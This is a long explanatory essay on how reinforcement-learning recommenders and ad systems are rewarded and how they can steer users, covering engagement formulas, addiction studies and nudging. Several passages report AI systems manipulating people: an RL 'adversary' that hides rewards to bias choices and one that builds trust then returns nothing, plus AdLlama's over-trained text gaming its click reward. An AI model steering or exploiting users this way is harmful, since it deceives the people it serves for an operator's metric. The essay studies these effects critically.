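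Recommendations can teach people about themselves only if they reflect what those people are like. Brown's other invented case is Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees conservative religious posts in her feed, concludes that she still behaves like a conservative and distances herself from her family. The software chose the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents, so she was trying to overcome a trait she never had. Brown concludes that recommendations need explanations before they can reliably help people understand themselves.

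Reinforcement learning makes good explanations more important and harder to give. If Hao lingers over a post out of curiosity, the software may show him ten more, and he may take them as further evidence about himself when it chose them mostly because of his reaction to the first. The software may also show him some posts only to see how he responds, which is called exploration, and an honest explanation of those posts would have to include that.

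## Satisfying users and serving them: what the reward measures

A feed satisfies users when it gives them what their current behaviour or ratings show they want. It serves them when it helps them get what they would endorse on reflection, as long as the service has not engineered that endorsement. A recipe site that helps someone cook a good dinner does both. A video feed at one in the morning may satisfy a viewer who keeps watching, but it does not serve them if they want to be asleep. The reward determines which of these aims an RL system is trained towards, and companies build rewards mostly from behaviour.

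### From clicks to a score

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), by Luke Thorburn, Priyanjana Bengani and Jonathan Stray, uses the term "value model" for the formula with which a platform scores each item. On most platforms, it is mainly a weighted sum of the probabilities that the user will interact with the item in various ways. Brown reproduces their simplified example:

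Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

Here P stands for a predicted probability. Suppose dwell time is in minutes and the software is ranking two posts. One is a friend's holiday photos, with a 20% chance of a like, 5% of a comment, 1% of a share and half a minute of dwell time. They score 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 2.00 = 2.45. The other is a clip of a politician losing his temper, with chances of 5%, 10% and 3% and one minute of dwell time, which scores 4.65. Dwell time supplies most of both scores. If the software predicts a 30% chance that the clip is clickbait, the clip loses 3 points and the photos come first. At 20%, the clip loses only 2 points and comes first.

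Engineers turn such a formula into an RL reward by replacing its predictions with what the user did, so a like earns 1 point and a comment earns 3. Neither version includes a term for whether the user was glad to have seen the post.

On 13 August 2026, the social network X, formerly Twitter, published the weights it uses to rank posts, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the code, explains that the ranking model makes about sixty predictions for each post. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20, each second of dwell time 0.004 and a report to the moderators −234. The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take each action, so rare actions need large weights to have any effect. A 0.1% chance of a report lowers a post's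 score about as much as a 47% chance of a like raises it. Some users wrongly concluded from the weights that one report cancels 468 likes.

The weights also change. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in a later release. By then a like was worth 0.708, so the penalty had grown in absolute terms but shrunk slightly relative to a like. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback in Twitter's 2023 formula because it lets people improve their feeds by marking what they don't want. This only helps users who make the effort to mark posts.

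The problem with behavioural rewards is clearest when the reward is viewing time. Suppose a woman watches a compilation of celebrity feuds for 40 minutes and rates it 3 out of 10 the next morning. She watches a woodworking lesson for 10 minutes and rates it 8. If each minute earns one point, the compilation earns 40 points and the lesson 10, so the software learns to recommend the compilation. More data would not help, because the software correctly predicted that she would watch for 40 minutes.

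The company could add her ratings to the reward, with each rating point counting as much as k minutes. The compilation then earns 40 + 3k and the lesson 10 + 8k, so the lesson earns more only if k is greater than 6. Somebody has to decide whether one rating point is worth more than six minutes of viewing, and they can't determine that from viewing records. The ratings also leave out what she would have done with the other half hour.

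### What a choice reveals

The usual defence of behavioural rewards is revealed preference, the idea from economics that someone who picks one option when another was available prefers the one they picked. The economist Amartya Sen attacked this inference in the 1970s. If "preference" means whatever a person chooses, then people choose what they prefer by definition, and we cannot learn from their choices whether they are better off. If it means something about the person's mind, an observer needs some reason to think the choice matched it. In Brown's account of Sen, someone who sees a smoker light up cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack. Sen thought observers needed sources besides choices, such as introspection and discussion.

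Brown applies this to a viewer who skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. The viewer may have enjoyed the second video and want more like it. Or it may only have been eye-catching, and the viewer may have no preference between the two, think the skipped one would have been a better use of time, or wish they had seen something else. The viewer's spouse may have started talking, or the viewer may have kept watching because they hated the video. The log records the same twelve seconds in every case, but they are a good reason to recommend similar videos only in the first.

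Some of these ambiguities disappear with enough data. Spouses interrupt all kinds of videos, so the interruptions average out over thousands of views. But more data won't resolve a conflict within the viewer. Someone who can't resist a kind of video but thinks it a waste of time will keep watching it, and the software will count each view as more evidence that they want it.

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish wanting something, or being drawn to it, from liking it once it arrives. Rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stopped seeking food but still made the facial movements of enjoyment when they tasted sugar. A click is closer to a measure of wanting, and a later rating to a measure of liking. Reflective preference differs from both. A person can enjoy a game and still wish they played it less, a kind of conflict Harry Frankfurt described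 with his idea of second-order desires. They can also be glad they watched a famine documentary that gave them no pleasure.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, analyzed how such conflicts affect a platform that wants only to benefit its users but can see only what they do. The platform resembles a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because the guests keep emptying it, even though some of them hope the host will take the bowl away.

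Each user in the model has two selves. With probability p, an item tempts the impulsive self, and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and it stays interested after each item with probability q. For each item, the user gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content and q its "span".

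A session has two parts. While the reflective self is interested, the user watches 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user stays only as long as the impulsive self finds each item tempting. This lasts another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts gives:

Expected items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

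If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self stays away from the app. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, increasing the moreishness has these effects:

| Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Benefit to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

The same term, p/(1 − p), adds to engagement and subtracts from benefit, so each extra item consumed out of temptation lowers the user's benefit by W. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, engagement peaks when the app is worth nothing to the user. As long as the user still gains something from the app, the platform can make it slightly more tempting without losing them. The platform sees engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quits, which fits the familiar case of a heavy user who announces that they are deleting their account.

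Longer sessions can also mean that the user benefits more. If there is no temptation and span rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the user watches 10 items and gets a benefit of 10. Session length therefore does not show whether a ten-item session is worth 10 or 0 to the user.

In practice, tempting items are often more enjoyable too. Suppose the value of an item rises by a for each unit of moreishness, while span stays fixed. The benefit then changes at the rate a/(1 − q) − W/(1 − p)², so more engagement means less benefit whenever

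a < W(1 − q)/(1 − p)²

With the same W and q as in the table, the right-hand side is 0.2 when p is 0, 0.8 when p is 0.5 and 5 when p is 0.8. In a feed with hardly any temptation, adding a little does no harm if the items also get slightly better. In a feed that is already very tempting, the items would have to get much better to offset the same increase. If a is 1 and v starts at 2, the user's benefit is greatest at about six items a session, while engagement peaks between 14 and 15 items, where the benefit is zero.

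Engagement can be a misleading measure even if nobody has an impulsive self. Suppose a platform stretches a cookery course over more videos, so that span rises from 0.8 to 0.9 but the value of each video falls from 2 to 1.4. People now watch 10 videos instead of 5, and their benefit drops from 5 to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the engagement-maximizing content can be worse for the user than the best available content only if it is more moreish, or if it has a longer span and a lower value per item. They also prove that if nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement gives users nearly the greatest possible benefit.

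The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, which is one of the points critics dispute. It also assumes that tastes never change and that the reflective self predicts temptation correctly. The last assumption makes platforms look less harmful, because it excludes users who underestimate how long they will stay and so may keep opening an app that leaves them worse off.

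### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with what users said they wanted to see. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online crowd-working site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

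Twitter's formula at about this time strongly favoured replies. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, the code that Twitter released that March gave a predicted reply the same weight as 27 retweets or 54 likes, and a predicted reply that the tweet's author would answer the same weight as 75 retweets. People reply to things that annoy them as well as to things they value, and the formula rewarded both kinds of reply.

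Participants rated the tweets Twitter picked slightly higher than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much the answers varied), but rated the political tweets it picked 0.18 SD lower. The tweets Twitter picked also expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents.

Engagement ranking did a little better than no ranking, even by users' stated preferences, so the overall result is less damning than some summaries of the study suggest. But the gain was 0.06 SD, which is small for a system meant to find tweets people want, and Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the service. The ranking failed on political tweets, where engagement and stated preference pointed in opposite directions. Bonk's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes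 ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), an Engadget report, suggests that the service still favors posts that provoke anger under its new name.

The study took a single snapshot of each feed, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also answered questions about every tweet, which people don't normally do when scrolling. The study asked what they wanted to see, but a person may be happy with every post in a feed and still wish they had closed it an hour earlier.

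### How much use people would rather avoid

The experiment that Brown cites, in which people limited their own screen time, was designed to measure that second kind of regret. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) define addiction as a combination of habit formation, where use today increases the desire to use tomorrow, and self-control problems, where people use more than they would have chosen in advance. In 2020, they had about 2,000 American adults install an Android app that recorded their screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

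To measure habit, the researchers paid a random group of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. This group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. To measure self-control, the researchers gave another random group the limit-setting tool, which reduced use by 22 minutes a day. Participants would give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests they expected to use the apps more than they planned without it.

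Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results. They estimated that without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day. This is more than twice the 22 minutes they measured directly, because in the model overuse also builds a habit that increases later use. The 48-minute estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds to price. The 22-minute figure may overstate the effect of a limit-setting tool alone, because the surveys guided participants to choose limits that matched their ideal use. The study also took place during the first year of the pandemic, before short-video feeds spread to most of these apps. Participants underestimated their future use by about 4%, so their forecasts were slightly less accurate than Kleinberg and colleagues assume.

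Participants varied widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones, and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

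People can overuse apps and still be better off having them. The brief puts the cost of self-control problems at roughly $20 billion a year across American social media users, and the value that users get from individual platforms, beyond what they pay, at $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. A reward for time spent counts every hour equally, whether or not it was worth it.

### Surveys, return visits and considered use

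The most direct fix is to ask people whether they are satisfied. X's code reserves the twelfth position in the feed for a survey. But answers are scarce. In 2018, when Facebook had over two billion users, it said that tens of thousands of people a week opted in to its surveys. A company that wants to train on satisfaction therefore usually has to predict it from behaviour, and the prediction can be wrong when behaviour is a misleading sign of satisfaction.

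Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the few answers users give about satisfaction to check engagement data, not to replace it. The company can rely on its behavioural data if changes that raise engagement also tend to raise satisfaction, and should rely on it less if they tend to lower satisfaction. Satisfaction can also be compared with session length. In their model, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions lengthen if temptation lasts longer than interest, and eventually rises if interest lasts longer. The company could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. Any time beyond that would measure moreishness, though eliminating it would be a strange goal, because people who never open the app have no regretted use.

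*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) describes a way to learn more from explicit feedback. The method treats value as a hidden variable that influences many kinds of behaviour, and it needs one signal whose relation to value is already known. A request to see less of something is a natural candidate, since few people make one about posts they value. The model uses that signal to estimate how much likes, clicks and other behaviour reveal about value. The researchers tried the method on millions of Twitter users. All its conclusions depend on getting that one signal right, and the model learns much less about people who never ask to see less of something.

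Long-term retention, or whether people keep coming back, is a more popular fix because it needs no survey. Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives a good reason to use it, because in the model the impulsive self can prolong a visit but only the reflective self decides to start one. If a change lengthens sessions while fewer people open the app, the content is probably tempting but not worth much. Retention also reflects some bad experiences that time spent misses, such as a wasted evening that puts someone off the app for a month.

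However, retention does not separate companies' interests from users' as neatly as this suggests. Jonathan Stray told Tech Policy Press that companies rank by engagement because it is good for long-term retention, and that such ranking is not universally bad for users. Both points fit the idea that people return to services they value, but people also return for other reasons. Over 70% of the participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up, which probably involves little reflection. A notification or a friend's link can also bring someone into an app before they have considered whether to open it.

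People may even return to a service that they wish did not exist. The 2026 brief cites work by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, who found that people valued social media when asked only about their own access, but that the overall benefit turned negative once the researchers counted the harm to those who stayed off. Each person had a reason to stay because everyone else did. Retention figures don't distinguish such people from satisfied customers.

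Arpit Agarwal and colleagues (2024) tried to separate considered return visits from impulsive ones. Their "System 2 recommender" uses the timing of people's visits after they see different content, attributing short-lived increases in visits to temptation and lasting increases to value. It then bases its recommendations on the lasting increases. This is better than counting visits, but it assumes that temptation fades faster than value. The bonus experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since three weeks of lower use still had an effect up to six weeks later. If habits last that long, they can be hard to distinguish from value in the data.

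Small changes to an app may reveal more. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break as a moment when the reflective self regains control. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, they were probably staying out of impulse. If autoplay greatly increases viewing of celebrity gossip but barely affects science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. If more people start switching on such breaks, engagement may be growing to users' detriment. These tests require some judgement about how a break or autoplay affects people, but they at least measure what users do at a moment when they can choose differently.

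### Goodhart's law and dependence

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control. The general version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Watch time and satisfaction may go together among the videos people happen to find, because most people turn off videos they dislike. But an optimizer searches for the videos with the highest watch time, and these include the few that hold people for some reason other than being good. In the Kleinberg model, when moreishness and value rise together, engagement is a good guide to benefit up to about six items. Beyond that point, benefit falls as engagement rises, and a platform that maximizes engagement will continue to fifteen.

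People who make content also respond to the target. X's ranking gives points for predicted replies, so they have a reason to write posts that solicit replies. According to Mick, X now labels posts that push people to reply, and X says that predicted replies to a labelled post do not count towards its ranking. Mick could not confirm that X was excluding these replies in practice. If it is, people will presumably look for ways to solicit replies without having their posts labelled.

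Rewarding use over many days is better than rewarding a single session, but it can still reward dependence. Suppose the woman who watched the celebrity compilation has a 50% chance of opening the app again the next day, and the same chance after each later visit. She will use it on 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 days on average. If she gets woodworking lessons instead, the chance is 90%, and she will use it on 10 days on average. At 40 minutes a day, the compilations total 80 minutes, while the lessons, at 10 minutes a day, total 100. The long-term reward therefore favors the lessons, correcting the mistake that a single-session reward would make.

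Suppose that she gets into the habit of falling asleep to the compilations, and the chance that she returns rises to 95%. She will use the app on 20 days, so the compilations now lead on return visits and lead by far on time. Her ratings still favour the lessons, which earn 10 × 8 = 80 rating points against 20 × 3 = 60. But habits can affect ratings too. If she comes to feel restless without the compilations, she may start giving them 5 out of 10 because they relieve the restlessness, much as a smoker enjoys the first cigarette of the day. The compilations then earn 100. A reward that combines satisfaction with retention, which is about as good as any in current use, would now favour the compilations.

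Allcott and colleagues propose a test that might detect this. They call a feature addictive if users choosing in advance would prefer not to have it, even though they use it in the moment, and merely engaging if they would be glad to have it. The woman might well decline a month of compilations if someone asked her beforehand. This test is closer to what serving a user requires than any rating given during or after use. But years of using the service may have influenced her answer, which becomes a serious problem when preferences change.

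### When behaviour is the better guide

People's considered preferences can also be wrong. In 2009, Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman reported that customers of an online DVD rental service kept documentaries longer than action films. One interpretation is that the customers were right to order the documentaries and lacked the willpower to watch them. Another is that people like to think of themselves as documentary watchers but don't much enjoy documentaries. A nurse who plans on Sunday to watch one on Thursday doesn't yet know how tired she will be after Thursday's shift. When she puts on a comedy instead, she is choosing with that knowledge.

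People can also tell a survey researcher that they want more foreign news without having to spend an evening watching it. And considered preferences are not always more admirable than impulsive ones. When Milli and colleagues rearranged participants' tweets by stated preference, the new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed at about the same level. In earlier work on Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues, by contrast, engagement ranking favoured people's own racial or religious group more than their stated preferences did. People may simply endorse political loyalty on reflection. The tweet experiment had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a larger selection might have included opponents whom readers wanted to hear. When the researchers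 broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more tweets from their own side.

Overriding behaviour also risks paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good without their agreement. A company that hides the compilations because it has decided that nobody could really want them is treating the woman as if she needs treatment. It may also be wrong about her, and she has no easy way to object. The 42% of participants who wanted no change in their phone use could fairly object to any rule that assumes they are addicts.

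This objection is stronger against a company that replaces users' judgement with its own than against one that asks users for theirs. The limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were not troublingly paternalistic, because participants chose them, could change them from the following day and didn't have to set any. A reward for watch time isn't neutral either, because when someone plans to sleep but is tempted by the next video, it rewards the software for keeping them watching.

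Behaviour is good evidence of what people want when their plans and actions agree, as they seem to for many users most of the time. It can also show that someone has quietly given up a plan, such as a language course they have put off for three years. It is weakest as evidence when people keep trying to change how they act. An app can recognize some of these cases from what users do deliberately. For example, if someone sets a time limit every Monday and breaks it every Wednesday, both actions are behavioural data, but a reward for time spent uses only the second.

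## Steering choices and attention through what users see

RL software can increase its reward only by changing the user's environment. It can change which items people see, their order, their wording and images, when it interrupts them, and what happens if they do nothing. These changes don't have to alter what people want. For example, a man who prefers documentaries to game shows can watch three game shows in an evening without his preference changing.

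### What the software can change

A system that chooses which items users see sets the options they choose from. *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2016) cites a press report that the average Facebook user had access to about 1,500 posts a day but looked at only 300. If an invitation to a friend's concert is among the other 1,200, the user misses the concert without having decided to skip it.

Order matters because people start at the top and stop early. A web search can return hundreds of thousands of results, but people are likely to visit only those on the first page or two. Suppose a man needs a plumber and calls the first one who seems good enough. If six of the ten plumbers on the list would do, he hires whichever of the six comes first, so the site has in effect picked his plumber without changing his standards.

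Wording and images affect how good an option looks before anyone tries it. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) cites experiments by Sandra Matz and colleagues with 3.5 million people. Advertisements that matched a person's extraversion or openness to experience drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ones. These figures are best cases, and comparing matched with mismatched advertisements exaggerates the gain over an ordinary advertisement.

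A system can influence users by acting when they are in a passing state such as boredom or tiredness. Burr and colleagues describe how game developers can track players' attention and adjust a game just before they lose interest and quit. A notification during dinner draws attention that the person had meant to give to someone else.

A default is what happens if the user does nothing. Autoplay makes watching another episode the default, so users have to decide to stop rather than decide to continue. Tired or undecided people tend to get whatever requires no decision, so switching the default changes what they watch, even though both options are still one tap away.

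### Coercion, deception, trading and nudging

Burr and colleagues classify the ways in which a learning system can move a user. They start from a simple model in which people roughly choose the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

Here a is an action, s is a possible outcome, P is the probability the person assigns to that outcome, and U is how much they value it. Real people take shortcuts because they lack the time and information to work this out.

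Suppose a woman with ten minutes on a train can read a news article or watch a celebrity clip. The article has an 80% chance of being worth 5 to her and is otherwise worth nothing, so its expected value is 4. The clip is certain to be worth 3. She would pick the article, but the company earns more if she watches the clip.

Coercion removes actions or puts conditions on them. For example, the app could keep the article locked until she has watched the clip. Burr and colleagues count an unskippable promotional video as mild coercion. Deception leaves her free to choose but gives her false premises. If the headline advertises a shocking revelation, she may expect the clip to be worth 5, and then get 3.

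Trading offers her something that benefits both sides. The software might find a different clip that she values at 4.5, or the company might add a discount worth 2 to her for watching the original one. Nudging works on her biases and mental shortcuts without changing the payoffs. If the clip starts playing while she is still looking at the screen, she may never compare it with the article, even though the article is still worth 4 to her and the clip 3. Burr and colleagues classify both trading and nudging as persuasion, a broader use of the word than in the debate over manipulation, where it usually means openly offering reasons.

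The four methods affect the woman differently, but each produces one view of the clip. A reward based on views therefore does not favor trading, unless the other methods drive people away within the period over which the software counts reward. An operator can ban some kinds of coercion and deception with explicit rules. A rule that permits trades and forbids harmful nudges is much harder to write, because the difference depends on why she watched, and the operator can't tell that from a click.

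Burr and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a 2012 experiment by Elena Hensinger, Ilias Flaounas and Nello Cristianini. The researchers compared the most-clicked articles among the top stories of six news outlets with less popular ones from the same day, and trained software to predict from titles and short descriptions which articles would be more popular. When they applied the model of BBC readers to 33 outlets, it ranked tabloids such as the Daily Mirror and the Daily Mail above the BBC.

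Burr and colleagues suggest that such software learns what people cannot resist instead of what they want. A less dramatic explanation is that everyone in the data had already chosen to visit the BBC, so their clicks showed which BBC story they opened first, not which newspaper they would rather read. A reader may rely on the BBC for accuracy and still open a tabloid-style story there first. Under either explanation, a feed that mixes many outlets and learns from such clicks will show that reader more tabloid stories.

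Nudges can also help people think, so they do not necessarily reduce autonomy. Burr and colleagues imagine an app that asks users whether they trust an emotional news story before they share it, or suggests a pause before they send an angry email. Such prompts use timing and interruption, as an addictive game does, but they give people a chance to reconsider.

### How feedback might produce compulsive use

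When a search engine answers a person's question, the person leaves. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the response reduces the need that started the interaction. Burr and colleagues argue that recommendations can create positive feedback, where the response increases that need, since watching one video may strengthen the urge to watch another.

Burr and colleagues describe a process in which the person and the software both learn. Someone who pulls down on a screen to refresh it sometimes finds a new message and sometimes finds nothing. When a reward is better than expected, the brain releases dopamine, which reinforces whatever the person just did, so they refresh more often. Meanwhile, the software records what they respond to and offers more of it. Heavier use produces more data for predicting their responses, and better predictions may increase use further. Burr and colleagues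 compare the variable rewards to those in gambling. An adaptive system could go further than a conventional slot machine, which doesn't learn what keeps a particular player playing.

The parts of this account are plausible, but there is little evidence for the whole loop. Burr and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the evidence was insufficient, citing reviews that found no conclusive evidence that heavy social media use can become an addiction. They also cite data from Time Well Spent, a campaign group, and Moment, an app that tracks phone use, in which people spent an average of 59 minutes a day on Facebook and 64% regretted their use. People who install such an app are probably more worried about their phone use than most. The experiment that paid people to use social media less gives better evidence that use builds a habit, but it did not test whether adaptive recommendations strengthen that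 habit.

### From nudges to hypernudges

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing financial incentives. A cafeteria that puts fruit in front of the chocolate cake nudges its customers toward the fruit. Yeung uses the term "hypernudge" for nudges that software personalizes and continually updates from data.

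Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. A driver can ignore either one, by putting up with the jolt or by not taking the suggested turn. The hump doesn't change, and it slows ambulances as much as everyone else. When a driver skips a turn, Google Maps suggests a new route based on the car's position and current traffic.

Data moves in three directions in such a system. The software adjusts the choices it offers a person in response to that person's behaviour and surroundings. It also sends data back to the company, which can reuse it for other purposes, and it adjusts each person's choices based on trends across the whole population. One change by Facebook can therefore affect millions of people at once, while a speed hump affects one or two cars at a time.

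Continuous adaptation makes it harder to refuse a nudge once and for all. Customers who know that a cafeteria puts fruit first can walk past the fruit every day. A system that rearranged the food for each customer might put yoghurt first the next day, then fruit again on a day when the customer looked tired. Customers would also find it harder to learn how the arrangement affects them and to allow for that effect, because the arrangement would keep changing.

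Google Maps is an awkward example for a critic, though, because the driver chose the destination and the constant updating helps them get there. Adaptation makes a nudge more effective, so it increases both the harm from a bad goal and the benefit from a good one. Yeung worries that commercial systems mostly have goals that suit the company. Yeung also calls hypernudges "extremely powerful", but makes a legal and philosophical argument and does not measure their power.

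### Training software to steer people in simple games

The most direct evidence that RL can learn to steer people comes from *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020). RL needs far more practice than human volunteers can provide, so the researchers trained their RL system, the "adversary", on simulated people. They first recorded how people played a game under ordinary conditions and trained a neural network to predict each next choice. The adversary then played against this network until it was good at producing the behaviour the researchers wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people recruited through an online crowd-working site.

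In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary tried to make them prefer one square, the target. Before each choice, it decided which squares would pay, but over the whole game it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The researchers trained the predictive network on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on another 157. Those 157 people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from squares with equal rewards.

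The adversary did this by controlling which rewards people saw. In simulations, it first rewarded choices of the target until the player settled on it. It then assigned rewards to the other square in rounds when the player was unlikely to pick it, so those rewards were used up without the player seeing them. If a player tended to try the other square once and then return, it placed a reward there just after they had left. When players moved away from the target, it briefly gave more rewards there to draw them back.

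This worked by changing the players' evidence about where to find smiley faces, while their preference for smiley faces could stay the same throughout. Every reward they saw was real, but the selection made the target look better than it was. In Burr and colleagues' terms, this is closest to deception, because the players acted sensibly on a false premise, even though nobody told them anything false.

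The adversary also needed an accurate model of its opponent. The researchers trained another version against Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm, and it steered Q-learning to the target 73.4% of the time. That version succeeded only 58.1% of the time against the network that imitated people, and the version trained to steer people succeeded only 55.2% of the time against Q-learning. This is some reason to think that detailed behavioural data makes steering more effective.

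The second game tested attention. In each of 350 rounds, people saw a shape and had to press the space bar unless it was the rare kind, which appeared in 10% of rounds. The adversary controlled when the rare shapes appeared, but not how many there were. The researchers trained the predictive network on 770 people and tested the adversary on 139, who made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. They excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors from the analysis. The adversary spread the rare shapes through the game but put more of them near the end, when people were more likely to make errors. It did not adapt to individuals, so the result was a single well-designed schedule, closer to a fixed nudge than to a hypernudge.

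The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with a partner played by the software. The researchers tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to return. They collected training data from 232 people, whose partner returned random amounts, and then trained two adversaries. They trained one to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. It made generous repayments early on, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the random partner did.

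The other adversary, tested on 155 people, aimed for equal earnings. If someone invested 10 units, the adversary received 30 and returned about a third, leaving each side with 20. The gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with the random partner or the greedy adversary. The two adversaries used the same training method and differed only in their reward.

These games leave out most of daily life. The players had no outside information, whereas someone choosing a restaurant can ask a friend or remember their last meal there. Only pennies were at stake, the games were short, and the choices were meaningless, so players had no plans or loyalties that would lead them to resist being steered. The software also had full information about the options and controlled every consequence.

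In other ways, steering was harder in the laboratory than it would be on a platform. A platform can reward rival options unequally or leave them out altogether, and it can learn from its users over several years. The experiments therefore show that software can find and exploit regularities in how people learn, but the 70% figure is not an estimate of how well a feed can steer people. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues rebuilt the predictive networks with only four internal units, which makes them easier to interpret, and proposed a way to audit services for reward schedules of this kind.

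### Advertising text trained on clicks

Meta has tested RL on advertising, a form of steering that people meet every day. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes a tool that suggests variations on an advertiser's own text. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of an advertisement. Meta's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best. Meta trained the tool's original language model to imitate curated advertisements, then used RL to train a new one, AdLlama, to write text that draws clicks.

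To train AdLlama, the engineers first trained a reward model on about 7 million pairs of older advertisements that differed only in their text. The reward model predicted which text in a pair had drawn the higher click rate, and it was right about 57% of the time on new pairs, against 50% for guessing. AdLlama then wrote advertisements, the reward model scored them, and RL made high-scoring kinds of text more likely. When training went on too long, the scores kept rising but the text became irrelevant or repetitive, so the engineers chose an earlier version of AdLlama.

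The trial ran for ten weeks from February 2024 and covered 34,849 American advertisers and about 640,000 ad versions. Jiang and colleagues randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate. The share of views that led to a click was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. This estimate of the increase is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13%, based on their standard error.

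Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, which gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from. This wider choice could have produced some of the extra clicks even if the average text was no better.

A click shows that an advertisement got someone's attention and that they acted on it, but not which of Burr and colleagues' methods was at work. A clearer description of a bookshop might bring in people who are glad to find it, which is a trade. A sentence that misleads readers or makes them anxious about missing a sale might draw as many clicks. A click also doesn't show that someone bought anything or was happy with it afterwards. Jiang and colleagues used the click rate as a proxy for purchases because purchases are rarer and make a noisier measure.

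The trial also provides little evidence about personalized steering. The reward model scored each text on clicks from everyone who saw it, and the engineers trained AdLlama once, on old data. RL therefore found wording that worked slightly better on average, rather than learning the weaknesses of individual readers. This conclusion does not cover the separate delivery system that decides who sees an advertisement.

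### Prompts towards a goal the user chose

Health apps use similar methods to help people do something they have said they want to do. HeartSteps is a phone app with a wrist-worn tracker that encourages inactive adults to move more. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* reports that the app's first version suggested walks of about ten minutes, tailored to the person's situation, and that its developers have kept improving it for a decade. They began with a six-week "micro-randomized" trial, in which the software randomly sent or withheld a suggestion many times for each person. Researchers could then compare what people did after a suggestion with what they did without one. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* reports that participants in a later, year-long trial of HeartSteps gave informed consent.

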